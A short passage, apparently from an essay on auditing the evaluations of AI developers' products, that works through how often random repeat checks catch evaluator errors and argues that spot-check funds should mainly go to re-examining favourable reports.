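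Finally, an assigned evaluator may be wrong, and there may be nobody to correct it. Repeat checks help less with this than the Gujarat results might suggest. Suppose evaluators miss one serious flaw in ten, and a second team repeats a random fifth of the evaluations. Even if the second team never makes a mistake, it will catch only a fifth of the missed flaws, so eight in every hundred serious flaws will still get through. The checks in Gujarat probably worked mostly by making auditors careful, which does little about honest errors.

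Using two evaluators for every important question would cut the figure to one in a hundred if their mistakes were unrelated, but they share methods and would often miss the same things. A cheaper safeguard is to let the developer publish a rebuttal or a rival evaluation, as Rule 706 lets litigants bring their own experts. That will catch many overly harsh findings. A developer has no reason to challenge an overly favourable report, and hardly anyone else has the access to do it, so the money for repeat tests should go mainly to checking favourable reports.
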